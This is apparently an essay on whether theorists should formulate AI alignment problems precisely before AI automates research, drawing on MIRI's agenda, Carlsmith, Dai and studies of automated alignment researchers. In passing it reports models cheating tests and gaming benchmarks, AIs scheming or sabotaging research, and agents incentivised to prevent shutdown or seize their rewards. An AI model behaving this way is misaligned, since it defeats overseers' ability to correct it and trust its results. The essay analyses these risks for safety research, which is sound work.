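Resolution's founders argue for theory from the opposite worry, that AI will produce too much research. If machines can run thousands of projects, someone has to tell real progress from apparent progress. The founders think theory helps because a project then has to pass two kinds of test, argument and experiment. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even a pseudo-proof is worth hundreds.

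A hypothetical example shows why a second kind of test might matter so much. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 ideas, of which ten are sound. An experiment that passes every sound idea and a tenth of the unsound ones leaves 109 ideas, fewer than one in ten of which are sound. If a theoretical check has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the experiment's, it cuts the 109 to about twenty, half of which are sound. But if the experiment and the theory share a mistaken definition of "safe", they will tend to pass the same unsound ideas, and the second check may remove almost nothing.

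One of Resolution's aims is an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low given enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. The founders plan to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as they can. All the automated work that follows depends on the definition of "unsafe behaviour" and the choice of assumptions, and a mistake in either would affect every later project. So it makes sense to put the best people on these choices first.

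The argument depends most on the theory fitting real systems well enough for a proof to rule out failures that would actually happen. Resolution's founders themselves call their theories and proofs "toy" and accept that a further experiment could always add to the confidence a formal proof gives.

Models do not yet match the best researchers' taste in questions and definitions, so the founders want people with that taste to direct a lot of AI work, much as universities give successful professors bigger labs. They would also collect data on these people's choices so that models can learn from them. If that works, people will gradually lose the advantage that makes formulating problems a good use of their time now.

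The founders are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not secretly working against them. Models make mistakes, and some will be very hard to catch where research depends on taste. AI's recent successes on Paul Erdős's problems came from running a system by itself on a large set of well-defined questions. Resolution expects to start with work closer to ordinary programming with AI, in which people and machines go back and forth, gradually building one large object. Its argument therefore supports early work on definitions, but not a plan in which people finish stating the problems and then hand them over to AI.

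### Problems that leaders can see

Stating a problem clearly may be useful even if nobody solves it. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved. His examples include models that help terrorists build bioweapons or express a desire for human extinction. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked, so leaders may well deploy without solving them. Dai writes that making such a problem highly legible is "almost as good as solving it", because leaders would then wait for a solution.

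Being legible in this sense is different from being crisp. ARC's conjecture about reversible circuits is crisp, but no chief executive would delay a product over it. "The model might help someone make a bioweapon" is legible to almost everyone, although nobody has defined it in a way a number theorist could use. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) uses "legible" for problems one can already write a paper on, which is much closer to crisp. Confusing the two meanings can make it seem that every new definition makes reckless deployment less likely.

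Stating a problem precisely could help leaders understand it. A stated requirement that the best mathematicians and the best AI have publicly failed to meet is harder to dismiss as philosophy than "we don't understand how an agent could trust a cleverer successor." Resolution's founders give a related reason for staying outside the AI companies. If their research turns up only obstacles, they want to be free to say so loudly.

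Dai's argument depends on leaders actually waiting, and commenters disputed that they would. One called this the "halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make companies deploy even a system with a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that the argument still works if applied only to problems that actually delay deployment. That is true, but if very few problems do, a theorist's new definition is unlikely to create another.

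Stating the problems precisely could also attract more people to work on them, whether or not leaders respond. Dai notes that problems illegible to leaders are often illegible to researchers and funders too, who then neglect them. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician writes of having no good answer for colleagues who now ask what they should do about AI risk. One reader suggested organising alignment's open problems into a form mathematicians could understand.

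People have tried this before, though. According to a commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented alignment around 2012 to 2014 as more of a mathematics problem than a programming one, and there was some attempt to break it into small problems for mathematicians. Someone in the thread also asked whether this approach ever drew anyone in or produced useful work. It would be good to know the answer before asking theorists to spend years doing it again.

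### When solving a problem does harm

Dai goes further and claims that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, because if leaders are waiting for a solution, providing one brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems they have not noticed. This concern applies to the strategy because problems are stated precisely so that AI can solve them quickly.

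To test the claim, suppose an AI system has two safety problems, A and B, and leaders do not know about B. Suppose also that leaders wait when they know of an open problem.

| State of problem A | Do leaders deploy? | Still open at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed and unsolved | Yes | A and B |
| Unnoticed and solved | Yes | B |
| Noticed and unsolved | No | – |
| Noticed and solved | Yes | B |

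If A is unnoticed and unsolved, leaders would deploy with both A and B open. Stating A precisely and having AI solve it would then be an improvement, because only B would remain open. Solving A does harm if leaders have already noticed it and are waiting to deploy until it is solved. People could use that delay to work on B, and an AI that solves A in a week ends the delay.

Leaders haven't noticed most questions in agent foundations, so Dai's claim gives little reason to keep AI from working on them. But combined with the strategy, the claim weakens his first argument. A legible open problem causes delay only until someone solves it, and the strategy assumes that AI solves precisely stated problems quickly. Dai's reasoning therefore favours making the obscure problems visible before AI solves the ones that leaders are waiting on.

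The worst case is a formulation that doesn't capture the original question. AI solves it and the company announces that the problem is solved, but the original question is still open and now harder to notice. A commenter on Dai's post had a related worry that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to produce answers that people rate highly.

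Other readers doubted that the harm is common. One observed that no company would delay a release because its written description of how the model should behave was mediocre, so improving that document would not bring the release forward. Dai himself reports Paul Christiano's counterargument that solving a less legible problem may require solving a more legible one first. This seems quite likely in agent foundations. For example, a theory of trust between an agent and its successor may need an account of bounded proof search. If so, it would make sense to let AI solve Levine's problem as soon as it can.

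### Spending early effort on direction

The oldest of these arguments comes from the philosopher Toby Ord and doesn't involve mathematics or AI doing research. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he asked when different kinds of work on threats to humanity's future are most valuable. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the less we know about what form it will take, so someone who spends ten years on it may find that she worked on the wrong risk or the wrong part of it. Other people might also have done the same work anyway, or done it more easily with later tools.

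Some work is nevertheless worth more if it comes early. A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less if it changes course sooner, and training people or improving organisations early brings benefits for longer. Effort can also produce more effort. Ord thinks an early hour spent building a movement could very well produce a hundred hours of later work. He considers it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction has ten times as much.

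On this view, proving a particular theorem about agents should wait, and deciding which questions alignment needs answered should come first. But formulating a problem is only partly a matter of setting direction. ARC set a direction when it decided that it needed explanations of how networks behave. Its later choice of reversible circuits with 3n bits was specific research, and it could have been wrong about circuits in the way Ord describes. The argument from timing is good only to the extent that formulating a problem resembles ARC's first decision.

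Ord's essay also assumed that roughly human-level AI would likely arrive between 2040 and 2050, which was 25 to 35 years away. Christiano and Wiblin now expect AI to start automating AI research within a year or two. A shorter wait makes nearsightedness less of a problem, because we can see more clearly what the systems will be like. It also leaves less time to benefit from a better course, a trained researcher or a larger movement. Both of Ord's factors of ten should therefore shrink, though we can't calculate by how much from his essay.

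Another of Ord's reasons for starting early, which he calls serial depth, may become more important. In some work, each stage has to be complete before the next can begin, so adding people doesn't speed it up much. Formulating problems often seems to be like this. ARC, for example, had to see what was wrong with each version of its conjecture before it could look for the next. Ord was less certain of this factor than of the others, and the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. That was a reason to wait when 25 years were left, but it is a reason to start immediately if only two are left, unless AI can get through the stages much faster than people can.

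Ord no longer plans around a single date. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters most for how people divide their work as a group. A field that took this advice would have some theorists formulate problems and others do work that will be useful only if AI takes much longer to arrive.

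## The objection that the problems will be restated anyway

Stating the problems early helps only if whoever eventually solves them still wants today's formulations. Those solvers will know how the most capable AI systems work, which theorists now have to guess, so they will probably prefer other definitions. If AI can restate the whole field in a few days of machine time, people who spend years on the first version will save their successors only those few days.

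This objection combines three claims that each need different evidence. Levine's question about how far FairBot must search for proofs shows how they differ.

- The statement is wrong. Perhaps cooperation between programs was never what mattered for safety, so the answer would not help anyone.
- The statement is right but obsolete. The question makes sense for short programs, but the agents people actually build may be neural networks about which nobody can prove much.
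- The statement is right but cheap to reproduce. A model asked to make FairBot realistic might arrive at the same question in a minute. Levine's repository, much of which language models wrote, makes this plausible.

The field's old problem lists give some idea of how often early statements of problems turn out to be wrong or obsolete, but not of how easily AI could have reproduced those statements, because no AI of the time could have tried.

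### An early dispute about chess

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the best-known of these lists in 2014, and readers immediately worried that it would become obsolete. In the comments on the forum post *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and thought the two would have to develop together.

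One reply in defense of the agenda used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a machine could, in principle, play by tracing the tree of possible moves and replies, then working backwards from the final positions. No computer can build the whole tree, but it is hard to see how anyone could have designed a good practical program without this idea.

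Shannon, though, could be sure he was working on the right problem, because chess has fixed rules and an exact definition of checkmate. Another commenter thought bridges and aircraft were a better comparison, since engineers knew the basic laws and still had to experiment. The agenda's defender conceded that experiments are necessary even before the theory, partly "to figure out which physics questions to ask". But if people need experience with real systems to know what to ask, they will probably have to revise the questions they wrote without it.

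### What became of MIRI's agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) names fourteen technical problems. Soares and Fallenstein tried to keep the agenda from becoming obsolete by choosing problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. MIRI released the agenda with six supporting papers (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014) and later retitled it for a 2017 anthology.

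It was sensible to state the problems independently of any particular AI design. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* listed designs for smarter-than-human AI that people were already building, including CogPrime, LIDA, ACT-R and SOAR. Today's leading systems are large neural networks and don't descend from any of these. A theorist who had spent 2014 stating precise problems about CogPrime would have produced little that is useful now.

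MIRI also graded its progress each year, from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). The table combines the grades in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) with what had happened to the problems by 2018, when *Embedded Agency* first appeared.

| Area of the agenda | Grades for 2015, 2016 and 2017 | What happened | In *Embedded Agency*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | 5, 5, 2 | Logical uncertainty partly solved after a restatement, the rest open | Yes |
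| Decision theory | 3, 3, 3 | Open | Yes |
| Trust in successors, including tiling | 3, 4, 4 | Solved for limited kinds of agent | Yes |
| Error tolerance, including corrigibility | 1, 1, 2 | Open, with partial solutions | Corrigibility yes, low impact not listed |
| Learning human values | 1, 2, 1 | Open | Yes, under a broader heading |

Logical uncertainty is the clearest success, and the solution came with a new statement of the problem. In their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein asked for a satisfactory prior (a set of starting probabilities for logical sentences) that a limited reasoner could approximate. They admitted it was unclear which properties such a prior should have, or which were possible. The logical induction criterion instead requires that no efficient trader can exploit the reasoner's prices. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty"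 only nineteen months after the agenda.

Theorists can also be wrong about which statements are obsolete. One reason for abandoning ordinary Bayesian methods was that a reasoner who updates on each newly proved theorem can swing between belief and doubt forever. But according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), Sam Eisenstat later found a prior that solves one of the basic problems behind the move away from Bayesian methods.

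Tiling is the problem of how an agent can trust a successor, which may be its own future self. The agent can't check in advance what a cleverer successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be cleverer. It needs some general reason for trust. The natural one is "it reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound", but a formal system that accepts this argument about itself is inconsistent. Trusting without a reason fails too. Suppose an agent has to press a button some day and doesn't mind when. Each day it puts the job off because it trusts the next day's self to do it, so it never presses the button.

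Soares and Fallenstein studied this in formal logic, although they expected real agents to reason with probabilities. Working in formal logic could have made their results obsolete, but they report that many of the same obstacles reappeared in early probabilistic logics. By the end of 2018, Eisenstat had solved a version of the problem for logical inductors. *Embedded Agency* still describes the results on trust as limited to certain kinds of agent, such as those that settle for a good-enough outcome. Resolution's team is still working on trust.

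Decision theory has progressed less. The agenda asked for a theory of "what would happen if" that always identifies the best action available to an agent. The difficulty is clearest when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If it cooperates, so does the copy. But it is unclear what counts as a copy if the other program is written in a different language, or behaves the same way only 98% of the time. Nobody has answered these questions or replaced them with better ones. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* suggests this is because the theory has to describe logically impossible situations. On this view, someone must do the philosophical work of deciding what properties the description should have before a mathematician can start.

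Corrigibility means that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off. The agenda gives a small version called the shutdown problem, where the task is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press. Suppose the agent values finishing its job at 10. If it values being shut down at 0, it will try to keep people away from the button. If it values being shut down at 12, it will press the button itself. Setting both values to 10 removes both incentives, which is roughly the idea behind utility indifference. But an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and Fallenstein call utility indifference a partial solution.

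This is one of the more precisely stated problems on the list, and it has stayed relevant because people will want an off switch no matter how the system works.

The 2014 agenda's fourteen problems also leave out what *Embedded Agency* calls subsystem alignment, the problem of how to search for good solutions without accidentally producing another agent with its own goals. MIRI added this as a new category in 2018. The main result that year was a draft of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about machine learning systems.

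### How much the survival of the list proves

Few of the agenda's statements look plainly wrong, and most were still in use four years later, but this is weaker evidence against the objection than it seems. Garrabrant and Demski wrote *Embedded Agency* while working at MIRI, so the people who kept using the problems were hardly independent judges of them. Very general questions are also hard to make obsolete. "How can agents reliably reason about agents which are smarter than themselves?" will probably still make sense whatever AI looks like.

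The more precise statements of these problems changed more often. Logical uncertainty was first framed in terms of a prior over logical sentences and later in terms of traders betting on them. Work on tiling moved from formal proof to logical inductors, and ARC went through several versions of its conjecture before publishing one. The shutdown problem is an exception. But the strategy is to write precise statements, and in this small sample those were the most likely to need replacing.

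MIRI's change of direction might also be taken as a judgment on the list. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls that MIRI "mostly gave up" on solving its agenda in time. According to the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, agent foundations was a main focus from 2013, and in 2017 MIRI turned to research that needed more engineering. MIRI said in 2020 that this later research had "largely failed". In 2023 it made policy and communications its priority, partly because it had lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time. The agent foundations team left in mid-2024 to continue independently, according to *MIRI updates*.

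So finding better statements of the problems was not why MIRI dropped them. Gillen still recommends the agenda's papers as background. But MIRI conceded in its strategy update that alignment researchers, including its own, had made little progress compared with what was needed. MIRI gave no area of this research more than a 2 for 2018, counting only published results. Poor statements of the problems may be part of the reason, but we can't separate their effect from that of the subject's difficulty or the small number of people working on it.

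### Whether small problems brought in mathematicians

A problem can be useful even if someone later discards it, provided it attracts a person who goes on to work on the next one. The *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thread contains no direct answer to whether small mathematical problems ever attracted people this way, but MIRI's records provide part of one.

MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists thirteen participants at a three-day workshop on the agenda's problems in November 2016. Six worked at MIRI, two came from UC Berkeley, two from Google, and one each from USC and MIT. Several of the six from outside MIRI became important to the field. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had already co-written *Logical Induction*, and by 2018 he and Demski were MIRI researchers. Eisenstat produced the tiling result and the new prior.

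Outsiders therefore did some of the best work on these problems. But most people at that workshop had attended earlier ones, so the list shows who stayed, not how many came once and left. It also doesn't show whether they came because they were drawn to a neat puzzle or because they were already worried about AI.

MIRI's larger programmes are even harder to interpret, because they offered company, teaching and paid expenses as well as problems. In 2018, MIRI ran eight workshops for computer scientists, which led to one full-time hire and four internships, with about ten other participants likely to join within a year. A more mathematical summer programme received over 170 applications for 30 places, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before. Partly to find people to hire, MIRI also reimbursed mathematicians and others who organised their own workshops, but it had ended that scheme by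 2024.

Benson-Tilsen himself is now pessimistic, and writes in the 2026 thread that pointing people at the parts of the problem that matter doesn't seem to work. Another commenter thinks many of the problems are either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agrees. Better formulation might help with the ill-defined problems, but probably not with the ones that are too hard.

Attracting people may matter less now. According to a mathematician in the same thread who is moving into AI safety, Resolution's learning theory team has stopped taking applications because it received too many. MATS, a fellowship programme for alignment research, is looking for mathematically trained people to work on problems "where the right formalization is itself part of the work". It can therefore recruit people to formulate problems that haven't yet been stated precisely.

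### What a discarded statement leaves behind

Even if an early statement of a problem is wrong, people can learn from it what the next statement needs. The agenda's own questions about world-models came about this way.

1. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff stated the problem of learning precisely. An observer sees a stream of bits and has to predict the next one. The stream may come from any computable world, simpler worlds count for more, and the observer's score depends on its predictions.
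2. Hutter extended this to the problem that AIXI solves, in which the learner also acts and its score depends on the rewards it observes.
3. Soares and Fallenstein point out that such a learner can score well by seizing control of its own observations. A better score would depend on what happens in the world.
4. Suppose, then, that the goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Someone now has to say which part of the learner's model of the world is diamond. This is hard if the goal describes atoms and the model describes quantum physics.
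5. Solomonoff's observer, like Alexei, is outside the world it predicts. For a learner like Emmy, someone has to say which possible worlds contain her.

Steps 4 and 5 became named problems in the agenda. They would have been hard to state without the earlier versions, which were precise enough for people to see exactly where they failed. This is a good reply to the claim that a wrong statement is wasted. It is a weaker reply to the claim that statements are easy to reproduce, since an AI that could recognise each failure might go through all five steps in an afternoon.

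A successor can revise a statement that is right but obsolete, which should be easier than starting with nothing. When researchers took tiling from formal logic to logical inductors, they already knew that one kind of trust leads to inconsistency and another to endless delay. Nobody seems to have measured how much effort this saves. An early statement can also mislead. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* observed that human minds have no explicit logical prior and no general method for naturalised induction, the problem in step 5. The commenter argued that treating these as things an AI must have reveals a bias towards tidy, unified designs. If that is right, anyone who starts from MIRI's list is likely to inherit the bias.

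Even if AI can later reproduce the problem statements with little effort, someone will still have to decide whether its statements are right, and an independent human statement gives them something to compare with. Suppose people ask an AI to formalise "the system lets us turn it off", and it produces "if someone presses the button, the system shuts down". A person who had worked on the shutdown problem would notice that this version allows the system to hide the button.

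Soares and Fallenstein similarly argue that people who understand Bayesian inference could ask a machine for better approximations to it. Without probability theory, people would have to ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", which is much harder to delegate.

This reply justifies a fairly modest amount of work. A page on each problem, by someone who has thought carefully about how the obvious versions fail, might be enough for a comparison. The human and machine statements would also have to be independent, which is difficult because language models are trained on public text, probably including MIRI's agenda. If a model produces the same definition as the agenda, it may be repeating what was in its training data. Theorists who wanted a real check would have to keep their statements private until the model had produced its version, and in the meantime those statements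 couldn't serve as drafts for other people or draw them into the field.

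## The objection that AI will manage without human groundwork

AI might solve the problems of alignment theory without anyone stating them precisely first. It could begin with research that people know how to check, then use the results to make the rest of alignment research safe to automate. Or it could search directly for answers that experts would recognise when they saw them. If either approach works, the definitions that theorists spend the next two years writing may go unused.

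### Starting with work that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research aims to improve a single measurement, such as how well a model predicts text. In "normal science", people check results mostly through experiments and formal methods. He includes mathematics here because people have been fairly good at checking proofs, even without computers. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs can settle the question, so people have to judge by thinking and arguing. His main examples include philosophy and predicting the long-term future. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

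People have a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker one with conceptual research. Carlsmith quotes a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano about alignment. The audience couldn't decide even though both men were honest and human, and it would presumably find an AI's arguments harder to judge.

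Carlsmith therefore wants to automate the checkable research first. His plan has roughly four steps:

1. Build AI systems that do empirical alignment research as well as the best human experts. People can check this work against experiments, which run at computer speed.
2. Have these systems run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation itself. Some would test ways of helping people judge a piece of research, such as debates between AIs. Others would test ways of deciding whether to trust the system that produced it, such as examining its internals.
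3. Use the best of these methods to get conceptual research of the same standard from AI.
4. Do a great deal of that research on the way to a safe superintelligence.

One experiment for step 2 would use recent string theory results that a model has not seen. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, would try to reproduce the results with the model's help. In another, researchers would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance lets those people catch them. Carlsmith doesn't know how much such methods can achieve. He doubts that a giant team of average online workers could evaluate new string theory, even if someone divided the task into small pieces and AIs debated each one for them.

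### Where the plan needs problem statements

Formulation is part of step 3. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual alignment research include the logical induction paper and attempts to define agency. He explains in a footnote that work full of theorems can still be conceptual, because much of the contribution of formal alignment work is the formalisation itself, and no formal method can check whether a definition captures the intuitive idea behind it. He says the same about turning alignment questions into provable theorems. So on his account, AI could prove theorems reliably long before people can trust it to decide which theorems to prove. Until then, human formulations would be the only ones people had good reason to rely on.

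This doesn't yet show that anyone needs formulations during the interval. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that people can reach step 3 without major conceptual advances, much as they could build an AI that does physics research without doing much physics themselves. If he is right, a theory of trust between agents becomes useful only at about the time AI could write one. He allows that he may be wrong, and that the plan may run out of time even if every step is possible, so a theorist's definitions would be a safeguard against both risks.

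The plan also needs conceptual problems with known answers, so that researchers can tell whether an evaluation method works. Carlsmith admits that these are hard to find, and suggests narrow questions in analytic philosophy where experts agree on what counts as a forceful objection. Agent foundations also has a few examples. Researchers could give a model the conjecture about circuits that always output 1, which ARC rejected, and check whether it can identify why the problem is uninteresting. Unpublished cases would make a better test, so theorists could help with step 2 by keeping private records of the definitions they reject and why.

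Training AI to do alignment research also takes human groundwork. Carlsmith lists scarce data among the ways his plan could fail, because alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. People who formulate problems now add to both the examples and the pool of experts. This is a good reason for some people to practise formulating problems, but it would hold even if AI never solved any of them.

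### Searching for answers without stating the question

Donald Hobson's proposal to ask a model for short programs about which it can prove many short theorems rests on what he calls the Simple Alignment Solution Assumption. The assumption is that many alignment problems, such as corrigibility, have solutions with the following features:

- Theorems pin the solution down almost uniquely, as they do for probability theory.
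- It is simple once one has the right concepts.
- Experts can recognise it within a few days of work.
- It is a mathematical structure.

Logical induction is one of his examples of a simple solution. It is awkward to write in Python, but its description is short if it can refer to "all polynomial-time Turing machines".

An AI would search for structures like this, guided partly by how useful the theorems about them are. To measure a theorem's usefulness, Hobson would add it to the assumptions, generate random mathematical statements, and count how often it helped to prove or disprove them. He notes that "1=2" would score extremely well, because anything follows from a contradiction. People would add their own requirements and change them if they didn't like the results. Nobody would have to define "trust" beforehand, because an expert would recognize a candidate theory as what the field had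 been missing.

The objection holds in agent foundations only if each problem has something close to a single answer. Logical induction only partly meets that condition. Garrabrant and colleagues had to give up one of two conflicting properties, and someone who kept the one they dropped would have ended up with a different theory. The question of whether a capable system must be built like an agent seems further from meeting it. Even for Nim, the answer is yes under one definition and no under another, so there is no single answer to recognise until somebody chooses a definition.

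Experts also need a way to recognise the answer. Someone new to the logical induction criterion could judge it fairly quickly, because it provably implies most of the properties that researchers had wanted. An AI could supply those proofs, but the list of properties came from people, who had been adding to it for decades. The list was much less than a precise problem statement, but it was still groundwork, and the field has no comparable list for trust in a successor.

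AIXI shows how recognition can go wrong. It is simple, mathematical and in some respects optimal, so it looks like the answer to "what is an ideal agent?" Its faults, such as the incentive to seize control of its own rewards, are easy to see now that people have written about them, but an expert with three days to assess AIXI when Hutter proposed it might well have missed them. Hobson himself expects the search to turn up AIXI-tl, a version with limits on time and program length. He mentions it as a danger, and wants to restrict access to the results to people who won't rush to run the first code they see.

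Checking the results of a search also takes expert time. If a search produces 1,000 plausible candidates and each takes three expert-days to assess, the total is 3,000 expert-days, or more than two years of work for Resolution's five-person agent foundations team. Stricter requirements would leave fewer candidates, but writing such requirements is most of what formulating a problem involves. So if Hobson's assumption is true, theorists can stop well short of a finished problem, but they should still write down what they want from an answer and which tempting answers are wrong.

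### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) gives evidence of how AI does alignment research when it has a clear target. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated researchers from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and had them correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These behaviours included sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth), deception, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

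For each failure, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posted the score where the other four could see it. A separate monitor rejected methods that trained on test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

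Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks to measure progress on each failure. For each benchmark they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero, so the AI researchers couldn't make up for failing one benchmark by doing well on the others. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although the arithmetic mean would be 33%. The researchers also couldn't use methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

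For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For almost all failures, they also showed up in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult conversations. When the AI researchers optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

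Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. The people had worked in technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method did better than the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average. The study acknowledges that the comparison was uneven. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

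In another comparison, which is harder to dismiss, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and 30 without them, and the two groups did about equally well. An AI researcher cost around $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150.

### Whether benchmarks count as groundwork

On one reading, this study supports the objection. The AI did just as well without experienced researchers' guidance as with it. Nobody needed a theory of honesty to reduce deception, only some tests that dishonest models fail. Even the tests may not need much human work. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, using scores from Petri audits instead of the public benchmarks. After about 60 hours, the improved model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's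 full alignment training. Chen and colleagues also suggest building a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.

The other reading is that people had already done the groundwork. Before the AI researchers started, somebody had noticed sycophancy, distinguished it from politeness, and written several tests that measure it in different ways. Even in the experiment with Petri, people chose the ten failures. Chen and colleagues write that the AI researchers have nothing to improve against without a benchmark, and name unknown and rare failures as a weakness of the approach. The human ideas that added nothing were ideas for solving the problems, and the case for stating problems early also includes the prediction that human solutions will soon be worth little.

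The second reading fits the experiment better. Chen and colleagues also see evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AI finds promising methods and people refine them. But the groundwork in this study was a set of tests for behaviour that existing models already show. This differs considerably from defining trust between an agent and a cleverer successor, since there is no such system to test yet. The study therefore gives good reason to write benchmarks early, but only weak reason to write theory early.

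This is why the word "well-characterized" matters. The version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits it from the title and states that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper refers more cautiously to evaluations that people specified beforehand. Fallible humans chose the benchmarks, which, according to the paper, are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. The study also does not establish whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

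### Errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by a group at the UK AI Security Institute, had already argued that checkable results like these would not be enough. It argues that plans like Carlsmith's could lead people to release a dangerous system with great confidence, even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, is a co-author.

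Bowkis and colleagues worry about the judgement at the end of the process. Before developers release a new model, someone has to combine all the research into an estimate of how likely it is that the model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. They call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task because it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. The lack of clear criteria would be less of a problem on its own, since people can recognise a picture of a bus even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one.

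Scientists have often made poor judgements of this kind. Most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley and then Einstein's theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't depend on later correction, because a misaligned system could already be in use by the time anyone corrects a wrong assessment.

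Human alignment research contains errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research would be harder to find:

- Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss.
- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is in a test.
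- Copies of the same model share weights and training data, so they tend to be wrong together.
- AI can produce far more research than people can review carefully.
- Some arguments may rely on concepts that no human can follow.

These arguments don't measure how many errors reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues do cite evidence that models cut corners when tasks are hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4% of their 1,601 cases, and most of it was resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. They note that their AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

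### What a human-written problem would prevent

A precise problem written by a person deals with several of these dangers, provided the solution is a formal proof. Suppose a theorist defines when an agent may trust its successor, and an AI proves in Lean that a design satisfies the definition. Lean's kernel checks only whether the proof follows the rules of its logic, so an AI trained to please reviewers gains nothing by making the proof look convincing. The kernel rejects strange mistakes as well as ordinary ones, and it can check an argument that no human could follow. Carlsmith makes the related point that AI systems that want to sabotage research have fewer ways to do so where people can use experiments and formal methods than where people can only argue.

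The definition is also free of the AI's errors, because the theorist wrote it. Bowkis and colleagues expect that AI researchers will eventually design their own measures of alignment, and think these are more likely than human ones to contain flaws that people can't easily spot. Every later project that optimised for a flawed measure would inherit the flaw. If they are right, people should keep writing the central definitions for as long as they can. But human definitions contain errors too, and reviewers who share the theorist's assumptions will tend to miss them.

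Someone still has to decide what the theorem implies about the system that developers want to release. The theorem is about an idealised agent, the system is a trained neural network, and no proof checker can determine how closely they correspond. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty for experiments, where researchers measure something related to alignment and then have to judge how relevant it is. A precise statement may make the differences between the agent and the system easier to see, because its assumptions are explicit, but it doesn't remove them.

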